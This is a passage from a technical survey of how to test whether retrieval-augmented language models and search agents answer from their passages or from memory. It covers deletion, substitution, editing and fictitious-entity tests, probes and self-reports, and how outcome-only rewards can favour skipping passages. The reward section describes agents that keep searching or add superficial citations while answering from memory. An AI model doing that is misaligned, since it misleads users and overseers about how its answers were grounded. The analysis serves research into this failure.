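F1 gives partial credit for words shared with the reference answer. Subtracting the second term gives a document no credit for an answer the reader could already give without it. The two measures were almost unrelated, with a rank correlation of −0.026. For 35.7 per cent of the documents, deletion hurt the search even though the document did not help the lone reader.

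That doesn't mean a third of the documents determined the answer, because deleting a document could count as harmful merely because the agent took an extra turn. If the reader could already answer correctly without the documents, even a passage stating the answer would show no gain. The method can also miss useful documents, since deleting one of two passages that state the same fact may change nothing. Still, the Hawaii example shows that deleting a passage just before the answer can't establish that it was useless to a search agent, because the deletion tests only whether the agent still needed the text at that point.

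### Swapping in irrelevant passages

Irrelevant passages avoid the problem of blank input, since the reader still gets text in its usual format. The basic quantity is accuracy with these passages. Carragher, Jha and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Memorization and Retriever Performance in Retrieval-Augmented Vision-Language Models*, built two measures on this idea for models that answer questions about retrieved images. Their Parametric Proxy Rate compares accuracy on random sources with accuracy on the correct ones:

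$$\text{PPR} = \frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{random sources}}}{\text{Acc}_{\text{correct sources}}}$$

Their Unsupported Correctness Rate is the share of correct answers among questions for which the retriever found none of the correct sources. They tested both measures on WebQA, a benchmark that labels the correct sources for each question.

| Model | Parametric Proxy Rate | Unsupported Correctness Rate, random sources |
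|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.32 | 17.4% |
| Qwen2 | 0.53 | 26.0% |
| Qwen2, fine-tuned on WebQA | 0.77 | 44.9% |
| MH-VoLTA, fine-tuned on WebQA | 0.82 | 59.5% |

Carragher and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning makes models rely more on memory. The fine-tuned models did need the images less, but they may only have become better at guessing. More than 60 per cent of the questions in the categories the paper lists are yes-or-no questions, and the rest ask for a colour, a number or a shape. A model can learn in training which answer is most common for a given wording without memorising any fact about the pictured object. MH-VoLTA in particular is a small classifier that picks its answer from a set of keywords.

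The other difficulty is that sources treated as irrelevant may still support the right answer. When Carragher and colleagues gave Qwen2 sources from a good retriever instead of random ones, its Unsupported Correctness Rate rose from 26.0 to 43.8 per cent, even though the model's memory was the same. They found that supposedly wrong sources often contained enough evidence to answer the question, and a good retriever would return more of these. They acknowledge that both measures assume a wrong source can't support the right answer.

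Abstention can also hide much of a reader's memory in this test. Readers A and B could recall 70 answers with no passages but gave only 45 correct answers with irrelevant ones, because they declined 40 questions. Their Parametric Proxy Rate is 45/90, or 0.5. ChatGPT behaved similarly when Xie and colleagues gave it one irrelevant passage.

### Editing the fact

An edited passage creates a knowledge conflict, so the answer is evidence of which source the reader used. The researcher counts old answers, new answers and all other answers, and can compute the memorisation ratio by dividing the number of old answers by the total of old and new answers. Reader A's ratio is 5/(5 + 83), or about 6 per cent, and reader B's is 60/(60 + 25), or about 71 per cent.

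Changing a passage shows only which source a reader uses when the passage conflicts with its memory. Reader A might still answer "Paris" from memory when the passage also contains "Paris", and use the passage only when the two differ. An implausible edit can make a reader that normally uses its passages appear to rely on memory, because it may reject a passage that is obviously false.

*LastingBench* includes an example of this. Fang and colleagues used a strong reasoning model to find the parts of a long text needed to answer a question, and then had a language model rewrite them to contradict the original. In their illustration, "Dubai" becomes "Mars". A reader that keeps to "Dubai" after that may have good judgement. From several rewrites, they chose the one with the highest score on a formula meant to measure how strongly it contradicts the model's knowledge:

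$$\text{score} = \text{PPL}(q) - \text{PPL}(q \mid \text{rewritten passage})$$

Perplexity (PPL) measures how poorly a language model predicts a text, and q is the question. As printed, the formula favors the passage that makes the question easiest to predict. It isn't clear why that passage would contradict the model's memory most.

After the rewriting, exact-match accuracy on HotpotQA fell from 72 to 42 per cent for DeepSeek-V3 and from 69 to 45 per cent for GPT-4o. On 2WikiMultihopQA, it fell from 83 to 53 per cent for Qwen3 32B. But some scores on MuSiQue rose, such as from 23 to 33 per cent for Qwen 2.5 7B. Fang and colleagues attribute the falls to memorisation, but they don't report how many of the wrong answers were the old ones. The texts are long, so the old fact may have survived elsewhere in them, where a reader could have found it.

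They also told the model to pick a random alternative answer and rewrite the evidence to match. GPT-4o then scored 49 per cent on HotpotQA, only four points above its score with the selected contradictions. Llama 3.1 8B scored lower with the random answers (42 per cent) than with the selected contradictions (48 per cent). So selecting the contradictions added little difficulty for some models, and most of GPT-4o's drop occurred even when the alternative answer was random.

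Two further tests in *LastingBench* change the question but not the passages. In one, GPT-4o rephrased each question without changing its meaning. Qwen3 8B fell from 83 to 50 per cent on 2WikiMultihopQA, which Fang and colleagues take as a sign that it had memorised the original wording. On the same questions, GPT-4o stayed at 72 per cent, while Phi-4 rose from 63 to 80 and Claude 3 Haiku from 60 to 70. Memorising the original wording can't explain these rises, but a difference in clarity between the two versions could explain changes in both directions.

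In the other test, GPT-4o changed the question to contradict the original, and the models could answer "I don't know". Claude 3 Haiku still gave the original answer to 40 per cent of these HotpotQA questions, GPT-4o to 18 per cent and DeepSeek-V3 to 13 per cent. This is weak evidence that the models answered from memory, because the unchanged passage still contains the original answer. A model that missed the change to the question could have copied the answer from the passage, much as the Fusion-in-Decoder reader did when its passages were negated.

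Fang and colleagues used all these tests to choose which questions to rewrite, and marked 61 to 81 per cent of the questions in each benchmark. They write that a failure on the rephrased question counts only if the model answered the original correctly. Their published procedure omits that condition, so it would also flag questions that are too hard for the model. The percentages are therefore a poor estimate of how much the model had memorised.

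### Replacing every familiar name

Editing one fact leaves the rest of the passage familiar. Another approach is to replace all the names, so that memory has little to offer in the first place. Gu and colleagues did this by building two collections of documents with the same structure, one about real entities and one about invented ones. The names stay consistent: if Toronto becomes Metrovale, the University of Toronto becomes the University of Metrovale. They define the knowledge advantage as

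$$\text{KA} = P_R - P_S$$

where P_R is performance on the real version and P_S performance on the invented one. They argue that invented documents alone aren't enough. If a model fails on them, the question may be too hard, or the model may lack knowledge it would normally use, and only the real version can help to tell which. In their experiments, retrieval narrowed the gap between the two versions but didn't close it.

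In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) used the same paired design and also examined the wrong answers. They started with 100 documents, mostly introductions to Wikipedia articles on famous subjects, and wrote 12 questions for each. They made ten fictitious versions of every document, with new names, dates and numbers. Some questions ask for a stated fact, while others require arithmetic, reasoning about time or another inference. For a third of the questions, the document doesn't contain the answer and the model should say so.

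They took care to keep the altered documents coherent. If a text reports fourteen casualties, nine injured and five dead, the new numbers must also add up. Dates must stay in order, and people's ages must be plausible. They also softened phrases such as "the greatest sprinter", which would identify the real person even under a different name. A language model drafted the annotations and 15 people checked them, correcting almost half of the question-and-answer pairs. These steps are meant to avoid contradictions like those Xie and colleagues got from entity substitution.

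All nine models did worse on the fictitious versions. On reasoning questions whose answers changed with the document, they lost 6.5 to 8.1 percentage points on average, and the largest drop for any one type of question was 15.7 points. When they got a fictitious reasoning question wrong, their answer matched the real-world fact only 1.0 to 3.2 per cent of the time, so they seem to have recalled the real answers less often than the accuracy scores alone would suggest.

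To check whether the models had nothing to recall because the names were unfamiliar, Tighidet and colleagues kept the real names and changed only the dates and numbers. In the four models they tested, 2.0 to 3.2 per cent of the wrong reasoning answers then repeated the real-world fact, so familiar names didn't lead to much more recall. The prompt may have helped keep recall low, because it told the models to use only the document and to answer "Cannot be determined" if the document didn't settle the question. Such instructions strongly affected the models that Jeripity Venkata tested.

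Familiar names may simply make a text easier to follow. On reasoning questions with the same correct answer in both versions, the nine models' score changes ranged from a loss of 6.0 points to a gain of 1.5, and three models had statistically significant losses. Those three lost accuracy even though an answer recalled from memory would still have been right. Individual answers also changed in both directions. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, 5.5 per cent of its correct answers about real documents became wrong in the fictitious versions, while 2.1 per cent of its correct answers about fictitious documents had been wrong in the real ones.

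Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost 20 points on SeedRG's regenerated HotpotQA even with the right passage, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost only 3.4 points across all of *MemoReason*. The models and questions differ, so the comparison is rough. But if unfamiliar names lowered scores so little in documents that people had checked, some of the loss under SeedRG probably came from faults in its automatic rewriting.

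### A minimum protocol

The four tests measure different things, so a researcher needs more than one to tell whether a reader uses its passages. The steps below address the main alternative explanations.

1. Ask every question twice with the passages unchanged. The share of answers that differ shows how much change to expect without any intervention.
2. Ask again with no passages, once allowing the reader to decline and once demanding a best guess. Count right, wrong and declined answers separately, and record which questions the reader can answer from memory.
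3. For a search agent, delete the retrieved text just before the final answer. Then repeat the deletion with any statement of the answer also removed from the agent's queries and reasoning. To find out whether a passage helped the search itself, delete it where the agent first read it and rerun the search from there.
4. Replace the passages with irrelevant ones of similar length and format, after checking that they neither contain nor imply the answer.
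5. Edit the answer in every passage that gives it. Use a plausible substitute of the same type, and adjust any other statement that depends on it. Count old answers, new answers, other answers and refusals, and don't infer recall from lost accuracy alone.
6. Make an edit of similar size that leaves the answer unchanged. If accuracy falls here too, the editing itself is causing some of the errors.
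7. Give the results separately for the questions that the reader can answer from memory, along with their number. Reader B's memorisation ratio is 71 per cent over all 100 questions. On the 70 it can recall, it gives 60 old answers and 5 new ones, so the ratio is 92 per cent. The overall figure is lower only because it includes questions on which reader B had no choice but to read.

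## Can memory be detected when it agrees with the passage?

Edited passages can show whether a reader answered from the passage or from memory because they create a knowledge conflict. In ordinary use, though, most passages are presumably correct and the reader has often memorized the answer too, so reading and recall produce the same answer.

When memory agrees with the passage, no check on the finished text can show which one the answer came from. A citation looks equally good in both cases. So does the result of an entailment check, in which a second model decides whether the passage supports the answer, even if that model has no bias towards its own knowledge. Longer answers have the same problem. *When Context Leads but Parametric Memory Follows in Large Language Models* (2024) asked models to write about a topic with and without a text on it, and found that a model can produce similar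 responses.

A detector therefore needs other evidence, such as the probabilities the model assigned to its words, its internal computation, or its own account of where the answer came from. Developers also need test cases in which they already know whether the answer came from memory or the passage. Such cases are hard to get when the two agree, so researchers have mostly used labels for an easier question.

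### Comparing output probabilities

Le, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *RePCS*, run the same model twice on each question, once with the retrieved passages and once without. Each run gives a probability distribution over the possible tokens, P_rag with the passages and P_para without them. Their score is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another:

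$$Z = \sum_x P_{\text{rag}}(x)\,\log\frac{P_{\text{rag}}(x)}{P_{\text{para}}(x)}$$

The score is zero when the passages leave the distribution unchanged. The method flags an answer as memorised if its score falls below a threshold. Le and colleagues set the threshold using 500 questions they assume are absent from the model's training data.

They justify the score by assuming that a reader mixes its two sources:

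$$P_{\text{rag}} = (1-\eta)\,P_{\text{para}} + \eta\,Q$$

Q is the distribution the reader would produce if it used only the passages. η is the influence of the passages, from 0 if the reader ignores them to 1 if it uses nothing else.

An invented example shows what the score measures. Suppose each question has only two possible outputs, the right answer and a wrong one. The reader has learned the capital of France well but has barely learned who is mayor of a small town, and the passages state both answers clearly. The table gives the probability of the right answer and the score in nats (the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms).

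| Question | Memory alone | Passages alone | η | With both | KL score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of France | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.1 | 0.905 | 0.0001 |
| Capital of France | 0.90 | 0.95 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.017 |
| Mayor of the town | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.1 | 0.185 | 0.033 |
| Mayor of the town | 0.10 | 0.95 | 1 | 0.95 | 1.99 |

The score in the second row is 0.95 × ln(0.95/0.90) + 0.05 × ln(0.05/0.10), or 0.017. That reader took its answer entirely from the passages, yet it scores lower than the reader in the third row, which gave the passages only a tenth of the weight. Any threshold that flags the third row as memorised will also flag the second.

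If memory and the passages produced exactly the same distribution, every value of η would give the same P_rag and a score of zero, so comparing P_rag with P_para could not recover η. A low score therefore shows only that the passages made little difference to the output. This can happen because the reader ignored them, or because it used them and they agreed with its memory.

The mixture is also a strong assumption. A reader may combine one fact from a passage with another from memory and give an answer that neither would produce alone, which no value of η describes.

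Le and colleagues also claim to prove that the score can't exceed η²/(2(1−η)) when η is at most one half. The third row is a counterexample. With η = 0.1 the limit is 0.0056, but the score is 0.033, about six times as high. Their proof assumes that the χ² divergence, another measure of the difference between Q and P_para, is at most 1/(1−η)², which is about 1.2 here, but in this example it is 8.0. The method can therefore also miss a reader that mostly ignored its passages, if the passages disagreed sharply with its memory.

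Le and colleagues tested RePCS on Prompt-WNQA, which has 10,000 questions about wireless networks. They called half the questions contaminated, because the benchmark's fixed knowledge graph contains the answers, and half clean, because the answers depend on newly added measurements. RePCS reached an AUC of 0.918, compared with 0.853 for the best of three earlier detectors. AUC is the probability that a detector ranks a randomly chosen contaminated question as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is chance. At a threshold that caught 95 per cent of the contaminated questions (all but 248), RePCS also wrongly flagged 36 per cent of the clean ones (1,786).

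These labels record where the benchmark stores an answer, and Le and colleagues don't report whether the models could give the contaminated answers without passages. Fresh measurements may change the output more than general facts do, regardless of what the model recalls. The good AUC is therefore weak evidence that the method detects recall.

### Comparing internal states

A model's internal states might differ between reading and recall even when its output doesn't. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *The Attribution Blind Spot*, also run each model with and without the passage, but compare its hidden states, the vectors of numbers that it computes for each token at each layer. For layer ℓ they subtract the state without the passage from the state with it, both at the last token, and measure how far the difference extends in a chosen direction:

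$$\text{shift}_\ell = \langle h_\ell^{\text{with}} - h_\ell^{\text{without}},\; v_\ell \rangle$$

The direction v_ℓ is the one along which these differences vary most across 100 calibration examples. Each example becomes one number per selected layer, usually 10 to 20 numbers in total. A simple classifier takes these numbers and some measures of the output as input.

Across nine models of 7 to 32 billion parameters, the classifier reached AUCs of 0.71 to 0.95. Measures of the output alone, including the KL divergence, averaged only 0.58, and removing them from the full classifier made almost no difference. The classifier and RePCS were designed to predict different things, so these results don't test RePCS directly, though they look unfavorable to it.

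Yu and colleagues' classifier predicts whether a passage was in the model's training data. They labeled Wikipedia text from before March 2017 as seen and text from after February 2018 as unseen. But the models came out in 2024, so their training data may include much of the later text as well. The classifier may therefore have learned to tell older text from newer.

Yu and colleagues checked whether the classifier was only recognising topics. When they compared passages on more similar topics, the AUC changed by less than 0.06 for each of three models, but this doesn't rule out an effect of date. The method also did well on books, with AUCs of 0.84 to 0.97. It did no better than chance (0.48 to 0.55) on MIMIR, which takes its Wikipedia text from a single training corpus. Yu and colleagues attribute that failure to a confound in the dataset, but the same result would be expected if the classifier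 relied on differences in date or style that MIMIR lacks.

Even perfect labels of which documents were in a model's training data would not show whether it answered from memory or from the passage. A model can have seen a document without retaining the fact in it, and can know the fact from somewhere else. It can also know the fact and still read it from the passage. Readers A and B in the earlier example could recall the same 70 answers and might have had the same training documents, so their labels would be the same, even though A read most of those answers from the passage and B recalled them.

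Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't identify the source of any single answer. They also added noise to blocks of layers. In Qwen 2.5 14B, noise in layers 4 to 8 lowered the classifier's AUC by about 0.4, while noise in layers 19 to 23 lowered it by about 0.05 or less. This experiment locates the information the classifier uses, but it doesn't test whether the model recalled its answers.

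### Training a probe on known sources

Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026) came closer to labelling the source itself in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*. They built AttriWiki, a dataset in which only one source should be available for each answer, and used it to train probes, small classifiers that take a model's hidden states as input.

One of their passages is about the Battle of Evesham in 1265. They first ask the model in three different ways who was king of England at the time, and they count the fact as known if any reply is Henry III. If it is known, another model, GPT-4o mini, deletes every mention of him from the passage and adds an unfinished sentence that calls for his name, so the model can complete it only from memory. If none of the replies is Henry III, his name stays in the passage and GPT-4o mini removes a different name, so the model has to read the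 answer in the passage.

Brink and colleagues made about 24,000 to 27,000 examples for each of three models and recorded the hidden states at two points, the first token of the answer and the last token of the name. Their main probe takes a weighted average of all the layers and turns it into a probability that the answer came from memory:

$$p = \sigma\!\left(w \cdot \sum_\ell \alpha_\ell h_\ell + b\right)$$

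Training sets the layer weights α_ℓ, the vector w and the constant b, and σ maps the result to a number between 0 and 1. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of a classifier's predictions that are right with the share of each source's cases it finds. The "text alone" column gives the score of the better of two classifiers that received only the passage.

| Model | Text alone | Probe, first token | Probe, end of name | Layer with most weight (first token, end of name) | Probe on planted falsehoods |
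|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (32 layers) | 0.66 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 16, 14 | 0.77 |
| Mistral 7B (32 layers) | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 19, 14 | 0.81 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B (28 layers) | 0.68 | 0.91 | 0.94 | 21, 18 | 0.79 |

The information is most accessible around the middle of the network or somewhat later. A probe using only the final layer scored about 8 points lower on the first token. The text-only classifiers did much worse than the probes, but they still beat chance because well-known and obscure facts tend to appear in different kinds of passage.

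The probes also worked on two existing question sets without further training. On SQuAD, where the model was given a paragraph containing the answer, they correctly identified the passage as the source in 92 to nearly 100 per cent of cases. On WebQuestions, where it was given no paragraph, they correctly identified memory as the source in 96 to nearly 100 per cent. These scores are less impressive than they look, because a rule that answered "passage" whenever there was a paragraph and "memory" otherwise would be right every time on both sets.

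Brink and colleagues tested that rule by pairing known facts with irrelevant paragraphs, and the probe still classed 92 per cent of the answers as recalled. However, an unrelated paragraph that happened to contain the answer's exact words apparently misled both this probe and one with a small extra network. The first probe's accuracy fell to 72 per cent on Llama, and the second's fell to 54 per cent.

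The last column of the table gives results for a test with false statements in the prompt, where the model's answer shows which source it used. The AttriWiki probes did better than an earlier probe by Tighidet and colleagues (2024), which scored 0.64 to 0.76 even though it was trained on conflicts between prompt and memory. On Mistral, the AttriWiki probe scored 0.84 on geography but only 0.37 on facts about companies, which were largely missing from its training data.

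When Brink and colleagues gave the models passages containing answers they already knew, the probe labelled the passage as the source 87 per cent of the time. They take this to mean that models prefer the passage when both sources are available. That may be true, but nobody knows the right labels for these answers. In AttriWiki, the passage contains the answer in every "passage" example and in no "memory" example. A probe that had partly learned to detect whether the answer was visible would therefore also label these answers "passage", even for a reader like B. The test with unrelated paragraphs suggests that this is at least part of what the probe learned.

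### Copying heads and stored facts

Research on how models combine their sources could suggest what a detector should look for. As a model builds up its output, attention heads bring in information from the passage, and feed-forward layers then add to the result. Earlier research locates much of a model's factual knowledge in the feed-forward layers. *ReDeEP* (Sun, Zang and colleagues, 2024) used this division to study why Llama 2 7B sometimes writes statements that an accurate passage contradicts or doesn't support.

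They defined two scores. The first measures use of the passage. For each attention head, it averages the final hidden states of the 10% of the passage's tokens that get the most attention, then computes how similar that average is to the hidden state of the token being written. The second measures use of memory. It converts the model's internal state into word probabilities just before and just after a feed-forward layer, then computes how much the two sets of probabilities differ.

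On average, 1,006 of the 1,024 attention heads had higher passage scores in responses that human annotators marked as free of unsupported statements than in responses with such statements. The gap tended to be larger for heads that are good at copying tokens (correlation 0.41). Later feed-forward layers had higher memory scores in the responses with unsupported statements. Usually the copying heads had attended to the right text, but the model lost the information later as it wrote.

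Sun, Zang and colleagues also added noise to the attention of the copying heads and, separately, amplified the feed-forward layers most associated with unsupported statements. Both changes affected the probability of the accurate responses much more than the same changes made elsewhere in the model. This fits Pandere and colleagues' finding that suppressing a few context heads made models follow false statements far less often.

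This account is about failures that are visible in the text. A correct answer recalled from memory would be labelled accurate, and it might not have a high memory score either. The model's feed-forward layers scored lower when it knew the truth than when it didn't know the answer and made one up, so the memory score may reflect guessing more than recall. The passage score has a similar weakness, because a recalled "Paris" probably has a similar hidden state to the "Paris" in the passage. *Toward Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Sparse Autoencoders* (Xiong, He and colleagues, 2026) analyses the model's internal activity differently, but also looks for text that contradicts its sources or goes beyond them.

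Causal tracing applies even when memory and the passage agree. Researchers add noise to the tokens that name a question's subject, restore one part of the model's original internal state, and measure how much of the right answer's probability returns. In *From RAGs to rich parameters* (2024), restoring the feed-forward layers at those tokens in Llama 2 7B recovered an average probability of 0.2 without a passage and 0.0375 with one. The paper concludes that models make minimal use of memory when they have a passage.

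This is better evidence about the source than a correlation with unsupported statements, but the drop may have another cause. In the runs with a passage, the noise covered the whole passage as well as the subject, so restoring a few tokens may have recovered less because the damage was greater. The figures are also averages over 50 examples, and a model could take most of its answers from the passage while still recalling some from memory.

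### Can the model report its own source?

One could also ask the reader where its answer came from. Afendulev and colleagues studied how models produce their replies to that question, using the one-sentence documents about France and other subjects. They considered three explanations. The model might look at the document again, compare the answer with its own knowledge, or use information left over from when it answered.

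To separate these, Afendulev and colleagues edited the model's cache. As a model processes a text, it stores two vectors, a key and a value, for each token at each layer, and uses them when processing later tokens. The vectors stored for the same question can differ depending on the document before it. The researchers let the model answer, changed part of the cache, and only then asked for the source.

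Deleting the document from the cache or replacing it with another didn't change any model's report. A model that had read "The capital of France is Tokyo" and answered "Tokyo" still reported the document as its source after a sentence about another country replaced it, even though the model could quote the new sentence. A model that had answered "Paris" from memory also kept its report when a sentence confirming the answer appeared afterwards. So the models weren't simply checking the document again.

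The second experiment used pairs of runs with the same question and the same answer. In one run, the document stated that Paris was the capital, and the model reported the document as its source. In the other, the document was "Snow melted slowly on the hills", and the model reported its own knowledge. Afendulev and colleagues copied the cached question and answer from one run into the other and left the document unchanged. In every eligible case, all four models then reported the source from the run the cache came from. With longer Wikipedia paragraphs, they did so in 97 to 100 per cent of cases. Since the wording of the answer was the same before and after the copying, the models can't have relied only on comparing that wording with their knowledge.

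In two of the models, the researchers also found a direction in the cached values that separated runs with a supporting document from runs with an irrelevant one. Moving the values far enough along it reversed 99 to 100 per cent of the reports, while moving them equally far in random directions reversed at most about 1 per cent. The direction also affected the answers. When the models were told to follow a false document, moving the values towards memory during answering made one model give the remembered answer in 71 per cent of cases and the other in 51 per cent.

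The reports therefore depend on information from the original computation and aren't entirely made up afterwards. This doesn't show that they are reliable in general, because the researchers kept only runs in which the report already matched the one they expected, and they used only one wording of the question.

The expected reports are a particular problem when the document agrees with the model's memory. When a document stated that Paris is the capital, Afendulev and colleagues expected the model to name the document as its source. But they had chosen facts that each model could also answer from memory, and nothing showed that it had read "Paris" rather than recalled it. The cached information may reflect that a supporting document was available, whether or not the model used it. A reader like B might then name the passage as its source for answers it had recalled.

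To separate availability from use, one experiment kept the document fixed and changed only the instruction about which source to trust. The direction found this way also changed reports, but the instruction had changed the answers too, so the experiment didn't settle whether the cached information reflects availability, use or both.

### Access, labels and validation

The methods also differ in the access they need. The table compares this, what their labels mean, and how far an intervention supports them.

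| Method | Access needed | What the labels stand for | Support from an intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output comparison (Le and colleagues) | Token probabilities from two runs | Whether the benchmark's fixed graph contains the answer | None beyond the removal of passages that produces the score |
| Hidden-state comparison (Yu and colleagues) | Hidden states from two runs | Age of the passage, as a proxy for its presence in training data | Noise weakens the signal for training data; source of answers untested |
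| AttriWiki probes (Brink and colleagues) | Hidden states from one run, and a new probe for each model | Known fact deleted from the passage, or unknown fact left in it | Planted falsehoods give F1 of 0.77 to 0.81; agreeing passages untested |
| Passage and memory scores (Sun, Zang and colleagues) | Attention and hidden states | Unsupported statements marked by people | Changing the components affects accurate responses; recall of correct answers untested |
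| Self-report (Afendulev and colleagues) | A further question to the model | Source expected for each type of document | Copying the cache changes the report; steering changes the answer in conflicts |

Self-report is the only one of these methods that can be used with a service that returns only text. Le and colleagues describe RePCS as a black-box method, but it needs the probabilities of all the tokens. A developer training a search agent has full access to the model, but the weights change during reinforcement learning, so a probe fitted at the start may become inaccurate.

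The AttriWiki probes have the best support, because their labels concern the source of an answer and they did fairly well on planted falsehoods. They still need a test on passages that agree with memory. One option is to run a probe on two readers like A and B, one that usually follows edited passages and one that usually keeps its old answers, using the original passages. A reader's behavior on edited passages doesn't prove which source it used for the originals, so an imperfect match between that behavior and the probe's output would be hard to interpret. But if the probe's output were the same for both readers, it would probably be detecting something they share, such as what they know or whether the passage contains the answer.

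## Why can a reward for correct answers teach a reader to skip its passages?

If readers A and B each answer 90 of 100 questions correctly, A mostly by reading the passages and B mostly from memory, an outcome-only reward would give them the same total. Training on that reward would therefore not push B to read more. It could even push A to rely on memory, because the reward depends only on whether answers are correct, and on some questions memory produces correct answers more often than reading does.

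Chen and colleagues, who built MedAgent-R1, explain the incentive partly by effort: guessing from memory and adding a superficial citation is accurate and takes less effort than careful reading. But an outcome-only reward doesn't penalize effort, so the saving matters only if a developer adds a penalty. Even without one, the reward favors skipping the passages if answering from memory is correct more often than reading them.

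### Two strategies and one preference

Suppose a reader has only two strategies. Reading gives the right answer with probability p_R, and recalling gives it with probability p_M. A single adjustable number θ, the reader's preference for reading, sets the probability π_R that it reads. With two options, the usual softmax rule for turning preferences into probabilities is

$$\pi_R = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\theta}}$$

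If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the expected reward is

$$J = \pi_R\,p_R + (1-\pi_R)\,p_M$$

The derivative of π_R with respect to θ is π_R(1−π_R), so

$$\frac{dJ}{d\theta} = \pi_R(1-\pi_R)(p_R - p_M)$$

Training moves θ in the direction of this gradient. The first two factors are always positive, so the direction depends only on which strategy succeeds more often, not on whether the answer came from the passage.

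The first two factors do affect the speed. Their product is 0.25 when the reader uses both strategies equally and approaches zero as either one takes over. For the same difference in success, a reader that reads only 2 per cent of the time is pushed towards reading about a thirteenth as strongly as one that reads half the time. A reader that usually recalls is therefore slow to change, even after reading has become the better strategy.

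Reading can fail in two ways, since the passages may lack the answer or the reader may not extract it:

$$p_R = P(\text{passages contain the answer}) \times P(\text{reader extracts it})$$

For example, if these are 0.6 and 0.9, p_R is 0.54. Reading is then less accurate than recall if p_M is 0.68 and more accurate if p_M is 0.14. For a reader that uses each equally often, the gradient is −0.035 in the first case and +0.10 in the second.

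The 0.6 and 0.9 are invented, but the two recall rates come from real models. The version of MedAgent-R1 that Chen and colleagues trained on outcomes alone answered 67.75 per cent of medical questions correctly when it received, in place of its search results, a notice that nothing relevant had been found. The 3-billion-parameter model that Cheng and colleagues started from answered 14 per cent of Natural Questions correctly without retrieval. These rates aren't directly comparable, because the medical questions are mostly multiple-choice, which makes guessing easier, and the medical agent had already finished training.

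### One group of eight

GRPO uses sampled responses because the true success rates are unknown. Suppose a reader samples eight responses to one question. Four use the passage, and three of those are correct. The other four come from memory, and all are correct. The mean reward is 0.875 and the standard deviation is about 0.331.

| Responses | Number | Reward | Advantage of each | Total advantage |
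|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read, correct | 3 | 1 | +0.38 | +1.13 |
| Read, wrong | 1 | 0 | −2.65 | −2.65 |
| Recalled, correct | 4 | 1 | +0.38 | +1.51 |

The advantages of the four reading responses sum to about −1.51, and the advantages of the four recalling responses sum to about +1.51. (With the sample standard deviation, which Cheng and colleagues use, the totals are −1.41 and +1.41.) Each correct reading gets the same positive advantage as a correct recall, so the update encourages those three responses too. But the one failed reading gets a negative advantage seven times as large, so the update as a whole discourages reading relative to recalling.

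This agrees with the derivation. For a reader split evenly between reading and memory, with success rates of 0.75 and 1 respectively, the formula gives a gradient of −0.0625. Averaging the group's advantages gives −0.19, which is −0.0625 divided by the standard deviation. Within a group, GRPO's normalisation therefore changes the size of the gradient but not its direction. A single failed reading may be bad luck, but over many groups the luck should average out and leave the difference in success rates.

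If the fourth reading had also been correct, all eight rewards would be equal, and the reward would not favour the four responses that used the passage. Groups with only correct answers become common as training improves accuracy. If each response independently has a 90 per cent chance of being right, 43 per cent of groups of eight will be entirely correct, compared with 0.4 per cent if the chance is 50 per cent. On questions a reader has mastered, the reward therefore does little to weaken or strengthen a habit of answering from memory. Updates from other questions can still change the habit, because all questions share the same weights.

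Every step of a response also receives the same reward, as *FaithMed* (2026) notes. If an agent searches, ignores the results and recalls the right answer from memory, the update reinforces both the search and the recall. The agent could then keep searching while relying very little on what it finds.

### The best strategy is selective

Real readers can earn more reward by reading the passages for some questions and answering from memory for others. A reader with a single preference for all questions would end up always doing one or the other.

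If the illustrative reader, with a recall rate of 0.68, can identify exactly which 68 of 100 questions it can answer from memory, it can recall those answers and read for the other 32. Reading adds about 17 correct answers (0.54 × 32), for a total of 85. Always recalling would give 68, and always reading would give 54. This assumes that retrieval works equally well for familiar and unfamiliar questions.

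A reader could instead read first and fall back on memory when the passages don't contain the answer. It would get 54 right by reading and 0.68 × 40, or about 27, by recall, or 81 in total. The four-point difference comes from passages that it misreads without noticing. If it were less sure of what it knew, reading first could score higher. Reader B resembles the reader that tries memory first, and reader A resembles the one that reads first, but an outcome-only reward hardly distinguishes them.

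The incentive should therefore teach a reader to skip passages only on questions it can answer correctly from memory. How selective the reader becomes depends on how well it can identify those questions. If it can't identify them at all, the single-preference model is more accurate, and training on mostly familiar questions could teach the reader to answer unfamiliar ones from memory too.

On some tasks, agents can answer almost nothing from memory. *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (2026) compared several agents on 830 questions that require long searches. On 366 of these, some agents retrieved the key evidence and others didn't. Those that did were right 73.8 per cent of the time, and the rest 2.2 per cent. If these were the success rates of one agent with and without the evidence, searching would produce more correct answers than recall if it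 found the evidence more than about 3 per cent of the time.

Agents trained on outcomes also don't necessarily stop searching. *AdaSearch* (2025) re-evaluated a released 7-billion-parameter version of Search-R1 and found that it searched for every question, even those it could have answered from memory. Search-R1's reward doesn't penalize searches, so an unnecessary search doesn't lower the reward if the answer is still right. In *DeepResearcher* (2025), the number of tool calls rose during training for questions of every difficulty, and kept rising for the hardest questions after it had levelled off for the others.

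The trend varies by training method. *Self-Assessment Reinforcement Learning for Search-State Awareness in Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) found that the number of distinct queries fell over training under two existing methods, AutoRefine and ReSeek. The paper interprets this as increasingly repetitive or shallow searching, though an agent that learns to write better queries would also need fewer of them. None of these counts can show whether an agent used what it found.

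### Familiar questions and weak retrieval

The balance between reading and answering from memory depends on the questions, the search engine and the model. Jin, Yoon and colleagues trained the same 7-billion-parameter model with four search engines, one of which returned random passages (*An Empirical Study on Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning-Search Interleaved LLM Agents*, 2025). The agent with random passages had to rely on memory and guessing, so its accuracy is a rough estimate of p_M after training. The last column of the table is the best engine's recall, presumably the share of questions for which it returns a passage containing the answer. All figures are percentages.

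| Question set | Accuracy, random passages | Accuracy, best engine | Best engine's recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 23.7 | 48.1 | 46.2 |
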